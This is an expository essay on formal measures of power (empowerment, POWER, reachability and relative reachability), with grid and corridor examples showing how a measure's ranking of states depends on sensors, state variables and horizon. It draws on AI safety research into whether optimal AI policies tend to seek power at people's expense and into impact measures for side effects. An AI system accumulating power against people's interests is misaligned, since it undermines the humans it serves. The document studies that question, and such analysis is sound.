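# How formal measures of power depend on representation, abstraction and time horizon

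## What the measures compute and what must be chosen first

Formal measures of power assign a number to how much an agent (a robot, a piece of software or a person) can do from its current situation. Researchers use them to give robots something to pursue when they have no task, and to study whether capable AI systems would tend to accumulate power at people's expense. The two best known are empowerment, which comes from information theory, and POWER, which averages over the many goals an agent might have. Both are calculated from a model, and the number can change depending on what someone has chosen beforehand to include in that model.

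*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) simulates a robot on an endless grid of square cells that contains one box. At each step the robot can move to a neighbouring cell or stay still, and it pushes the box if it walks into it. In five steps it can end up in any of 61 cells. When the robot's sensor reports only its own position, it scores 5.93 bits wherever it stands. When the sensor also reports the box's position, the score rises near the box, to as much as 7.79 bits. The robot, the box and the physics are the same in both calculations, so the increase comes entirely from recording the box's position.

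### States, sensors and horizons

Most work on these measures starts from a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on earlier history. Textbook MDPs also include a reward function, which gives each state a number for how desirable it is. Empowerment is calculated without a reward function, while POWER uses many.

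A sensor turns the state of the world into a reading. It may report the whole state or a small part of it, as with the robot whose sensor left out the box. The state variables, sensors and actions together form the representation of the agent and its world.

The model also needs a horizon, which is how far ahead the measure extends. The horizon can be a fixed number of steps, n, or it can be set by a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that makes later events count less. An event t steps away gets the weight γ to the power t, so with γ at 0.9, an event ten steps away has about a third of the weight of an event now. Discounting has no sharp cut-off, but *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a formal study of a person who takes advice from an oracle, gives the usual rule of thumb, an effective horizon of about 1/(1−γ) steps. This is ten steps when γ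 is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99.

### Empowerment

Empowerment treats acting as sending a message. The agent's next n actions are the message sent, the world is a possibly noisy channel, and the later sensor reading is the message received. If someone could infer a lot about the agent's actions from the reading alone, the agent has a lot of control over what it senses.

Mutual information puts a number on this. Write A for the sequence of actions and S for the later reading. The entropy H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading, in bits, before anyone knows the actions, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once they know them. The mutual information is the difference:

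I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

This quantity depends on how often the agent takes each sequence of actions. Empowerment removes that dependence by taking the most favourable case, the largest value over all probability distributions p(a) on the action sequences:

empowerment of state s = max over p(a) of I(A;S), starting from s

So empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it does. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same reading, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable readings has one bit of empowerment.

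Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field. Each action sequence leads to exactly one reading, so H(S|A) is zero and only H(S) is left to maximise. If the agent can reach k different readings, H(S) is largest when all of them are equally likely, and its value is then log₂ k. The agent can always achieve this by picking one action sequence for each reading and choosing among them with equal probability. Action sequences that lead to the same reading count only once. The robot's 5.93 bits are log₂ 61, and 7.79 bits correspond to about 221 distinguishable combinations of robot position and box position. With noise there is no such shortcut, and empowerment is usually computed with an iterative procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

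The arithmetic is easier to follow in an even smaller world, a corridor of five cells numbered 1 to 5. A robot in it can move left, stay or move right, and if it walks into an end wall it remains where it was. Its sensor reports which cell it is in, and nothing is random. From cell 1, "left" and "stay" both leave the robot in cell 1 and "right" takes it to cell 2, so there are two possible readings and the one-step empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. From cell 2, the three actions lead to three different cells, so the one-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Cells 3 and 4 have the same value as cell 2, and cell 5 has the same value as cell 1. A robot that maximised one-step empowerment would therefore leave the end cells, but the three inner cells would be equally good by this measure.

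### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a different idea, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward function R, and the ability to achieve it as the optimal value V∗(s), the largest discounted total of reward that any way of behaving can collect from state s. Averaging V∗(s) over a distribution of reward functions gives a first version of the measure. The final one makes two corrections:

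POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average over R of (V∗(s) − R(s))

Thorstad (2026) restates the reasons for both adjustments in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a philosophical critique of arguments built on this theory. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Future rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1−γ). The factor divides the total by this sum, giving a weighted average of reward per step.

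Under the simplest distribution, each state's reward is an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can move at once to the better of two states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. In general, the largest of k draws averages k/(k+1).

The same rule gives POWER in the corridor. When γ is close to 0, only the next step matters. The end cells have two cells within one step, so their POWER is about 2/3, and the inner cells have three, so theirs is about 3/4. When γ is close to 1, the time spent walking to the best cell barely matters, so the POWER of every cell approaches 5/6, the average value of the best of five cells.

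Empowerment and POWER agree about the corridor at the short horizon, but they can disagree elsewhere. Empowerment in its original form considers only the outcome after n steps, while POWER counts reward along the way. Turner and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small environments. In the first, the agent can choose its intermediate and final states independently; in the second, the choice of intermediate state determines the final state. Empowerment is the same in both for every n, although the agent plainly has more control over the course of events in the first. Turner and colleagues concede that a version of empowerment defined over whole trajectories could handle such cases.

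Reachability measures and goal-based measures are two further families. Reachability measures count the states an agent can still get to, and noise-free empowerment is the logarithm of such a count. Goal-based measures add up how well an agent could achieve each goal on a list of possible goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) does this to count the effective number of goals a person can attain. All these measures are related. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, for example, treats POWER and empowerment as different single-number summaries of the same underlying ability to affect outcomes.

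### The choices behind a number

None of the formulas yields a number until the modeller has filled in its inputs.

| What the modeller fixes | Empowerment | POWER | Goal-based measure of Heitzig and Potham |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an outcome | The sensor reading | The states that carry reward | The events that count as goals |
| What counts as an action | The list of actions, and whether the agent commits to a sequence or reacts as it goes | The list of actions; the agent always reacts to the current state | The list of actions, with a model of how people choose among them |
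| How far ahead to look | n steps, or γ in newer versions | γ | A discount factor for each person |
| How much each outcome counts | Nothing to set, since the maximisation supplies the probabilities | A distribution over reward functions | The goal set, and an exponent that favours reliable success |

Reachability measures need the same inputs as noise-free empowerment. All the measures also need a time-step length. If the variables are continuous, empowerment needs a noise level too, because without noise it can be infinite.

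Some of these inputs have changed since empowerment was first defined. The original version used fixed sequences of actions and observed the result exactly n steps later. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sequences with skills, meaning policies that react to what happens, and replaces the fixed n with a random stopping time whose typical length depends on γ. Both versions are called empowerment, but they can give different values for the same state.

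The choice of outcome often rests on a judgement about what is worth controlling. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, trained agents to seek empowerment in the survival game Crafter, where a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights enemies. The researchers computed empowerment over the player's inventory and left out health, hunger and thirst. An agent with a lot of control over its exact health would, among other things, be good at lowering it, and the researchers did not want to reward that. Their reason is sensible, but it comes from their view of what the agent should care about, not from the definition of empowerment.

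### Changes of level and changes of ranking

A different model can change every score but leave the states in the same order (a change of level). It can also change the order (a change of ranking), and with it the state that a power-seeking agent would prefer.

The corridor gives a simple example of the former. Suppose the robot carries a lamp that it can set to on or off with every move, and the sensor reports both the lamp and the cell. Each outcome now has two versions, so the end cells go from 1 bit to 2 and the inner cells from 1.585 to 2.585. The difference is still 0.585 bits, so the robot has the same reason as before to leave the ends.

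The choice of variables can change which states empowerment ranks highest. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" in a walled arena with a ball. When empowerment covered all 42 variables of the simulation, including joint angles and positions, the ant walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there, with room on every side. When empowerment covered only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball. The policy that steered the ant had all 42 variables in both runs, and the runs differed only in which variables' changes counted as outcomes. The ant was trained to increase a learned estimate, designed as a lower bound on empowerment, rather than the exact quantity, but in both runs it went where the definition would lead one to expect.

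Other inputs can also change how a measure ranks states. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) describes a grid in which an agent that must commit to its actions in advance scores highest inside a corridor in one corner, while one that can react scores highest in the open centre.

A change in ranking matters more than a change in level because most uses of these measures are comparisons. An agent that maximises empowerment moves towards the state with the highest score, and adding one bit to every state's score does not change which state that is. Turner and colleagues likewise "consider power-seeking to be relative". They define one action as seeking more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. A change in level does matter for comparing two different agents, or for raising an alarm when a score passes some threshold.

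When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares actions by their average scores, and changing the scale can change which average is higher even if the order of the states stays the same. Suppose one action leads for certain to a state with two reachable outcomes, and another leads with equal chances to a state with one outcome or a state with four. In bits, the first action scores 1 and the second averages 1 (half of 0 plus half of 2), so they tie. In plain counts, the second action wins, 2.5 to 2, even though both scales rank the states in the same order. Such choices are guaranteed to stay the same only if the change of scale adds a constant to every score or multiplies every score by the same positive number.

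Researchers who work on empowerment have long known about this dependence. Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the choice of sensors and actuators can determine which state has the highest empowerment, and they called the selection of suitable levels of power and resolution "a current research question". *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) noted that the question of how to choose the horizon "regularly arises", and suggested that in some systems a characteristic horizon may emerge from the dynamics alone. Turner and colleagues objected to empowerment because its horizon, n, is arbitrary and ignores the agent's own discount factor, γ. That objection is fair for a system whose training fixes a γ. A person or a company has no given γ, so a modeller using POWER must choose one, just as a modeller using empowerment must choose n. In October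 2026 Ji and colleagues still listed the interplay between empowerment and representations of the world as an open question.

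## Which changes of representation alter which measure

The complaint that a measure of power "depends on the representation" can refer to several different operations. A modeller can rename, merge or split states, or list the same action twice, and a measure that changes under one of these operations may stay the same under another.

Three measures are enough to show the differences: empowerment, POWER with an independent uniform reward for each state, and a count of reachable states. The count includes every state the agent has some chance of being in after n steps. Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of this count, so this relationship can fail only when there is noise.

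Relabelling renames states, readings or actions one for one, without adding or removing distinctions. Coarse-graining merges several states or readings into one. Refinement splits one state or reading into several, and its effect on a measure depends on whether chance or the agent decides which of the new states occurs. Duplication adds an action that does exactly what an existing action does.

The five-cell corridor can show most of this with one addition. Suppose that cell 1 contains a display, which shows a digit from 0 to 9 whenever the robot is there. A modeller who ignores the digit has five states. A modeller who records it has fourteen: ten versions of cell 1, plus cells 2 to 5. Two different machines fit that longer list. In one, chance redraws the digit at every step. In the other, the robot picks the digit as part of any move that ends in cell 1. The scores for a robot in cell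 2, looking one step ahead (for POWER, with γ close to 0), are these:

| Measure, from cell 2 | Digit ignored | Digit recorded, set by chance | Digit recorded, set by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1.585 bits | 1.585 bits | 3.585 bits |
| Reachable states | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| POWER | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

A robot in cell 3 cannot reach the display in one step, so it scores 1.585 bits, 3 states and 0.75 in every column. The same pattern holds in general, for any state from which the agent can reach the states that the modeller has merged or split:

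| Change | Empowerment | Count of reachable states | POWER, independent rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Coarse-graining | Falls or stays the same | Falls or stays the same | Can rise or fall |
| Refinement by chance | Unchanged, if the new feature says nothing more about the actions | Rises | Can change; cannot rise if chance redraws the feature at every step |
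| Refinement under the agent's control | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Duplicated actions | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged, for an agent that acts optimally |

### Relabelling

Mutual information depends on probabilities alone. Written out in full, it is a sum over all pairs of an action sequence a and a reading s:

I(A;S) = Σ p(a,s) log₂ [ p(a,s) / (p(a) p(s)) ]

The values being summed don't depend on the names of the actions and readings, so renaming them only reorders the terms and doesn't change the total.

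This also holds for continuous quantities. Measuring position in feet instead of metres changes the probability densities but not the mutual information. As the appendix to *Estimating Mutual Information* shows, rescaling a variable multiplies the joint density and that variable's own density by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. *Beyond Normal* (2023) proves the invariance for any continuous one-to-one mapping. The unit of measurement therefore has no effect as long as the noise is rescaled with it.

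The same action can have different names in different states. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, give the example of a game in which button A makes a character jump and button B makes it crouch, and a second version with the buttons swapped. They prove that an agent trained to maximise empowerment will treat the two versions alike, so its "jump" skill presses A in one and B in the other.

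A lemma by Turner and colleagues shows that, for POWER, relabelling the states leaves every average of optimal values unchanged if the distribution over reward functions is permuted in the same way. For example, a distribution that always puts the only reward on the shutdown state gives that state the highest possible POWER, so renaming the states without moving the rewards would give a different answer. When the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, permuting them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the condition holds automatically.

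### Coarse-graining

A coarser sensor can never raise empowerment. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Suppose S is the original reading and S′ is a coarser one worked out from S alone. The actions then influence S′ only through S, and the theorem states that

I(A;S′) ≤ I(A;S)

for every distribution over actions. Take the distribution that is best for the coarse sensor. With the fine sensor it yields at least as much information, and the best distribution for the fine sensor yields at least as much again. So the maximum for the coarse sensor cannot exceed the maximum for the fine one. Relabelling is the special case in which S′ also determines S. The inequality then holds in both directions, which gives a second proof that relabelling changes nothing.

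The theorem doesn't determine how much each state loses. Suppose the corridor robot's sensor reports only whether it is in cells 1–2 or in cells 3–5. One-step empowerment in cells 2 and 3 falls from 1.585 bits to 1 bit, because the robot can still choose which side of the boundary to be on. In cell 4 it falls from 1.585 bits to zero, because all three moves give the same reading. Cells 2 and 4 therefore no longer have equal empowerment, though no cell's empowerment rises.

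Merging two states can lower an agent's empowerment even when the states offer identical futures. Bastankhah and colleagues computed empowerment in a small MDP where the agent can go to either of two such states. Empowerment at the starting state was 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2, or one bit) when the two states counted as separate outcomes, but zero when they were merged, because the agent could control only which of the two it reached.

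Giving the agent less information about its current state has a similar effect. Salge and colleagues distinguish the average empowerment of an agent that knows the state of the world from the empowerment of one that knows nothing about it, and cite a proof that the second is never larger. The game with the swapped buttons is an extreme case. A player who knows which version is running can choose between jumping and crouching, so empowerment is one bit. If the two versions are equally likely and the player can't tell them apart, each button produces a jump half the time, so empowerment is zero.

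Merging states can only lower the plain count, but it can lower or raise POWER. Merging the ten versions of cell 1 lowers the POWER of cell 2 from 0.92 to 0.75 if the robot sets the digit, but raises it from 0.71 to 0.75 if chance does. Unlike a sensor, coarse-graining for POWER can merge only states that lead to the same things under each action, as the ten versions of cell 1 do. Otherwise the next state would depend on which of the merged states the agent was in, and the result would not be an MDP.

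### Splits that the agent cannot steer

Let N be the extra feature that a refined model records, such as the digit on the display. The information that the actions give about S and N together splits into two parts:

I(A;S,N) = I(A;S) + I(A;N|S)

The last term is the information N adds about the actions once S is known. If N is independent of A given S, this term is zero, so I(A;S,N) = I(A;S). If that holds for every distribution over the agent's actions, the maximum over those distributions, which is the empowerment, is also unchanged.

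The random display shows how the cancellation works. Suppose a robot in cell 2 moves left, stays or moves right with equal probability. Without the digit, the reading has an entropy of 1.585 bits. Recording the digit raises this to 2.69 bits, because one time in three the robot lands in cell 1 and sees one of ten random digits. Even someone who knew the robot's move could not predict the digit, and this uncertainty averages 1.11 bits. Subtracting it from the total entropy leaves 1.585 bits, the same as without the digit.

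Adding a feature to the agent's sensor can raise empowerment even if the agent cannot control that feature. For example, suppose a machine tosses a coin and then lights a red or green lamp. The agent has two buttons. One makes the lamp red for heads and green for tails, and the other does the opposite. Whichever button the agent presses, the lamp is equally likely to be red or green, so empowerment is zero if the sensor reports only the lamp. If the sensor also reports the coin, the two readings together determine which button the agent pressed, and empowerment is one bit. Empowerment rises because the coin, although independent of the action, is not independent of it given the lamp.

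Bastankhah and colleagues build this distinction into their definitions by dividing the state into a controllable part, an uncontrollable part that affects how the controllable part behaves, and an uncontrollable part that does not. The coin belongs to the second part and a random display to the third. Only features in the third part are sure to drop out of the measure. The proof shows that recording such a feature as an outcome adds nothing, because it carries no information about which policy the agent followed. Reacting to the feature doesn't help either, because a policy that ignores it can produce the same distribution of controllable outcomes.

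They also tested whether trained agents behave this way. They added time-correlated random variables to a maze, a simulated ant and a kitchen seen through images, and trained agents with METRA, an existing method for learning skills. The learned representations varied at least about a thousand times as much with the real variables as with the random ones. This result is expected from the theorem, but it is evidence about what the agents learned to ignore, not a direct measurement of empowerment.

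The robot and the box are a simpler example. In a version where the box cannot move, Salge and colleagues report that the map of empowerment is identical whether or not the sensor detects the box. Either way, the box lowers empowerment nearby because it blocks the robot's path.

Chance alone can raise the count of reachable states. Recording the random digit raises the count from 3 to 12 in cell 2 and leaves it at 3 in cell 3. Maximising this count would make an agent move towards the display, although the agent cannot influence what appears there.

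POWER moves the other way. With a separate reward for each digit, the expected reward for a robot that heads for cell 1 is the average of ten independent draws. Its mean is still 1/2, but its standard deviation falls from 0.29 to 0.09. An agent benefits from spread because it can take an option when its reward is high and decline it when its reward is low. An option whose reward is almost always close to 1/2 is seldom better than a good alternative. The POWER of cell 2 therefore drops to 0.71, below that of cell 3, which it used to equal.

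This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. For each reward function, optimal value is the largest of several weighted sums of rewards, so it is a convex function of those rewards. Replacing one reward by an average of independent draws from the same distribution cannot raise the expected value of a convex function. If the agent has no choice, the replacement makes no difference. For example, a state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2 however many random versions it has.

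The argument assumes that the feature is redrawn at random at every step, so the agent cannot exploit it. Suppose instead that the display picks a digit at random when the robot enters cell 1 and keeps it until the robot leaves. A patient robot could then leave and return until it got the digit it wanted. With γ close to 1, POWER throughout the corridor would be about 0.93 (the average of the best of fourteen draws), compared with 0.83 when the model ignores the digit and 0.81 when the digit is redrawn at every step. An empowerment measure that allows the robot to react to the digit would also reflect this control over a seemingly random feature.

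### Splits that the agent can steer

If the robot sets the digit, all three measures rise. From cell 2 it can now bring about twelve distinguishable outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 12, or 3.585 bits. Its POWER is 12/13, the average of the best of twelve draws. In the equation for the split, I(A;N|S) is no longer zero, because the digit reveals part of what the robot did.

This can happen without the robot gaining any ability. It could have been setting digits all along while the modeller ignored them, just as the grid robot could push its box whether or not its sensor reported the box's position.

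### Duplicated actions

Adding a second "stay" button to the robot changes none of the three measures. The button leads to no new states, so the state count stays the same. POWER is based on the best available course of action, and a copy of an existing course is never better than the original.

Duplicating actions leaves empowerment unchanged because its definition maximises mutual information over the action probabilities. Suppose the robot in cell 2 has one "left" button, one "right" button and eight "stay" buttons. If it pressed all ten equally often, it would stay put 80% of the time, and the mutual information would be 0.92 bits instead of 1.585. Maximising gives the eight "stay" buttons a total weight of one third, which restores the value to 1.585 bits. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) compares the two calculations in a small example where many action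 sequences end in a state with no escape. With equal weights, those sequences dominate as the horizon grows and the result falls towards zero, while the maximised value still reflects the distinct choices.

Duplicate actions can matter to an agent that is still learning. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with an astronomically large number of actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to one final state, another action leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. An optimal agent has more POWER on the right because it can choose among three final states. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it has two options on the left and one on the right. Turner and colleagues define a variant of POWER that uses the policies an agent knows,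 and this variant is higher on the left.

### What invariance under relabelling leaves open

Two MDPs are isomorphic if some one-to-one matching of their states and actions preserves all the transition probabilities. With independent rewards, matching states in isomorphic MDPs have the same POWER. Renaming states and actions therefore doesn't change POWER.

POWER can still depend on modelling choices. The five-state and fourteen-state corridors can describe the same robot in the same building, but their states can't be matched one for one. An isomorphism requires such a matching, so it doesn't determine how many states a model should have. Thorstad bases an objection to Turner and colleagues' theory on a change in the number of states, replacing a single shutdown state with many.

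Empowerment therefore depends on representation in fewer ways than it first appears. It depends on which of the agent's possible effects the model counts as different outcomes. Renaming doesn't change it, and neither does adding redundant actions or random detail that reveals nothing more about what the agent did. POWER also depends on which effects the model distinguishes, but it is sensitive to random detail as well.

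Whether two actions are duplicates depends on which outcomes the model distinguishes. In cell 1 of the original corridor, "left" and "stay" are duplicates because both leave the robot where it is. If its sensor also detects bumps against the wall, the two actions have different outcomes, and the one-step empowerment of the end cells rises from 1 bit to 1.585 bits, the same as in the other cells. Almost any two physical actions differ in some effect, such as heat, wear or the position of a joint. Salge and colleagues consider the extreme case of a sensor that includes an action log, so that every sequence of actions gives a different reading. Every state then has the same empowerment, the logarithm of the number of possible sequences. For empowerment to rank one situation above another, the model has to leave out some differences that the agent can make, and the formula does not determine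 which ones.

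## State variables and sensors

Modellers usually leave out differences between states by choosing what the sensor reports. The box experiment shows the effect of this choice well because Klyubin and colleagues ran it in four versions, pairing each of two sensors with each of two kinds of physics. They could therefore change the sensor while keeping the physics the same, and vice versa.

### The box experiment

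On an empty grid, a robot can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells within n steps, which is 5 cells for one step, 13 for two and 61 for five. Klyubin and colleagues calculated five-step empowerment from each cell around a box in four versions of a grid world. In two versions the box is fixed, and a robot that walks into it stays where it was. In the other two, the robot can push the box. For each kind of box, the sensor reports either the robot's position alone or the positions of both the robot and the box.

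| Box | Sensor reports the robot only | Sensor reports the robot and the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box |
| Pushable | 5.93 bits everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |

From the cell next to a fixed box, the robot can reach 58 cells instead of 61. It can't enter the box's cell, and the detour puts the two farthest cells directly behind the box out of range. The base-2 logarithm of 58 is 5.86.

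When the robot can push the box but its sensor doesn't register the box, the empowerment map is flat. A robot that maximised empowerment would then have no reason to go anywhere, which is why Salge and colleagues describe flat maps as typically the least interesting for applications.

When the sensor includes the box's position, the flat map gains a peak near the box. Suppose the robot stands directly to the left of the box. In two steps it can reach 13 cells, as it can anywhere else, but it can reach three of them with the box in either of two places. It can end up where it started with or without having pushed the box. It can also get to each of the two cells diagonally ahead either through the box's cell, which moves the box, or around it, which doesn't. That makes 16 distinguishable outcomes, or 4 bits, compared with 3.70 bits on the open grid. With five steps there are many more such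 pairs of routes.

Klyubin and colleagues drew attention to the right-hand column of the table, where the sensor stays the same and the physics changes. Empowerment falls near a box that blocks the way and rises near a box that moves, although the measure contains no rule about boxes. This is a strength of the measure, but it depends on a sensor that includes the box. In the left-hand column, where the sensor omits the box, making the box pushable only removes the dip in empowerment around it.

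Along the bottom row, the physics stays the same and only the sensor changes. Salge and colleagues see a practical use for this, since someone who wants a robot to concentrate on moving about can calculate its empowerment from a location sensor alone.

### A reversal in the corridor

In the box experiment, adding a variable turned a tie into a ranking. Changing the sensor can also reverse a ranking, as the five-cell corridor shows. The table gives the one-step empowerment of each cell, in bits, for five sensors that all report something about the robot's position.

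| Sensor reports | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact cell | 1 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1 |
| {1,2} or {3,4,5} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} or {4,5} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both of the two readings above | 0 | 1 | 1.585 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 1 or elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the boundary between cells 2 and 3, as before, cell 2 has one bit and cell 4 has none. If the boundary moves one cell to the right, cell 2 has none and cell 4 has one bit. The corridor is symmetric, so nothing in its dynamics favours one boundary over the other. An engineer could install a light barrier in either place, and its position would determine whether a robot preferred cell 2 or cell 4.

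Installing both barriers restores the symmetry but puts cell 3 alone at the top, whereas with the exact sensor it is tied. The last row of the table is for a contact switch in cell 1, which moves cell 1 from the bottom of the ranking to a tie for the top and drops cells 3 and 4 from the top to zero. The data-processing inequality keeps every score at or below the exact sensor's score for the same cell, but it allows all these different orders. Some orders are still impossible. For example, no position sensor can rank cell 1 above cell 2, because every cell the robot can reach from cell 1 can also be reached from cell 2.

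### Sensors that record too much

These reversals come from sensors that leave things out. Recording everything does not fix the measure, because a sensor that includes an action log gives every state the same score.

In the corridor, where the robot has three actions per step, that score is n × 1.585 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the 3ⁿ possible sequences. This is the maximum possible score, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the actions, and n choices among three actions can have no more entropy than this. The action log therefore gives every cell the maximum score, so an end cell beside a wall scores as high as the middle of the corridor.

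With two steps, the scores develop as follows:

| Sensor reports | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final cell | 1.585 | 2 | 2.32 |
| The final cell and the last move | 2.32 | 3 | 3.17 |
| The final cell and both moves | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

The incomplete log in the middle row raises all the scores and leaves the order intact. The differences disappear only when every sequence leaves a distinct trace. (An action log also makes POWER equal everywhere in the corridor, if each logged state has its own independent reward.)

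Salge and colleagues call this failure the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Beings who know and can do everything find no structure in the world, and can interact with it meaningfully only through agents with limited knowledge and power, as the gods did through the human fighters at Troy. The name also covers an agent that can get anywhere within its horizon. In both cases empowerment no longer differs between situations, and Salge and colleagues conclude that an agent needs limits on what it senses and does before empowerment can guide it.

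A complete action log is artificial, but ordinary sensors can come close to providing one. A robot records most of what it did if it photographs its tracks after crossing fresh snow or keeps the readings from its joint motors.

### When two states count as the same

Without noise, empowerment depends on how many outcomes the agent can tell apart, whichever outcomes they are. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out that an agent's empowerment may stay the same if it replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, because it loses some possible states and gains as many others. They wanted to penalise AI agents for unnecessary damage, so they needed a measure that tracks particular states.

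They define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x;y) = max over policies of the expected value of γ^N

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. When γ is 1, this is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get there. A simple penalty is then 1 − R, where R is the reachability of some baseline state, such as the starting state, from the current one. Krakovna and colleagues reject this version because it gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, compares the agent's current state with the state it would be in if it had done nothing. For every state in the model they work out how much harder that state has become to reach, and they average these losses.

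Both versions need a rule for when a later state is the same as an earlier one. If a state of the corridor is just the robot's cell, the robot can always return to where it was, and with γ at 1 every reachability is 1. If the state also includes a clock, cell 2 at one moment and cell 2 a moment later are different states, so the robot can never return to a state it has left. The simple penalty then stays at its maximum after the first step, even if the robot stands still.

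Relative reachability works better when the state includes a clock, because it compares two states at the same moment, and most later states can be reached from both. It fails when the state includes an action log. Once the robot has moved, the log permanently records the move, so the robot can no longer reach any state whose log begins with "stay". It loses the same set of states however it departed from doing nothing, so breaking a vase is penalized no more than taking a single step. The excess detail in the state description brings back the insensitivity that relative reachability was meant to fix.

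Less extreme refinements change how much each kind of damage counts. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases and four states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Breaking the first vase makes two of the four states permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 1/2 when γ is 1. By symmetry, the penalty for breaking the second is the same. Suppose the modeller also records the colour of the first vase, and the agent can repaint it in any of nine colours as long as it is intact. The model now has twenty states. Breaking the first vase makes eighteen of them unreachable, so recording its colour has nearly doubled the penalty, to 0.9, while the penalty for breaking the second is still 1/2.

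Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, later restated the same idea in terms of goals. They reward the agent for remaining able to carry out an unknown future task, and treat every state of the model as an equally likely goal. Returning to the start is then one goal among many. They write that this reduces the problem of defining side effects to the "simpler problem of defining possible future tasks". But with equal weights, the list of states determines the tasks, so the painted vase still counts for more.

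The 2018 paper also contains a version for large state spaces, where the agent may be able to reach a state similar to the target but not the target itself. This version replaces the exact match with a score of e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between the state the agent reaches and the target. A distance that ignores the clock would solve the problem in the corridor, while one that is infinite for every inexact match would reproduce the original measure. Krakovna and colleagues leave δ open, so the modeller still has to decide which states count as similar.

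### The bucket of water

People can agree on all the physical facts and still disagree about which states are similar. In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands in front of the pool, and the fastest route involves kicking the bucket into the pool. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's.

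Whether the robot can undo the kick depends on how the water is described. If only the quantity matters, the robot can dip the bucket into the pool and fill it again. If the balance of salts matters, restoring it will take a lot of work. If the exact molecules matter, nobody will ever recover them. Armstrong adds that any of these descriptions could be the right one, because the water might be ordinary water, a mixture prepared for an industrial process, or water from the last bath of someone's late husband.

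The robot can't solve this problem by always avoiding the bucket, because almost every action does something irreversible under some description. A robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. Armstrong concludes that no measure of irreversibility or low impact can work without some information about human preferences.

Turner, the lead author of the work on POWER, objected in the comments on the post. He argued that his own proposal for limiting side effects, attainable utility preservation, measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of reward functions, not whether the action is literally reversible. In realistic settings, he said, these reward functions would apply to the agent's observations, so nobody would need to decide how to describe molecules. Armstrong replied that a random set of reward functions may or may not include some that depend on the salt,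 and that the robot's behaviour would vary accordingly.

Krakovna argued that a measure with no information about human values can't distinguish a bucket that matters to someone from one that doesn't. She thought this was the real difficulty and the molecules were a distraction. Her argument concerns coarse-graining. Even if a measure gave the same answer for every representation that separates the situations people value differently, the modeller would already have to know what people value to tell whether a given representation separates them. Turner called her summary cogent, although he disagreed about what a safe agent needs.

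Another participant in the discussion suggested that the difficulty of replacing the water could stand in for human preferences. Few reward functions depend on exact atoms, so an agent that preserved its ability to pursue most of them would take more care with a mixture that was hard to recreate. This works for the industrial water but not for the bathwater, which is easy to imitate and which the widow values for being the original.

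Krakovna told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that an impact measure both useful and independent of human values is probably impossible. However, she and Armstrong had agreed in 2019 that the measure might need to account for only part of what people value. She suggested giving some states more weight than others, and inferring the weights from how people have already arranged the world. A modeller could then correct for the painted vase without a complete theory of human values, but the correction would depend on information about people that no formula for reachability contains.

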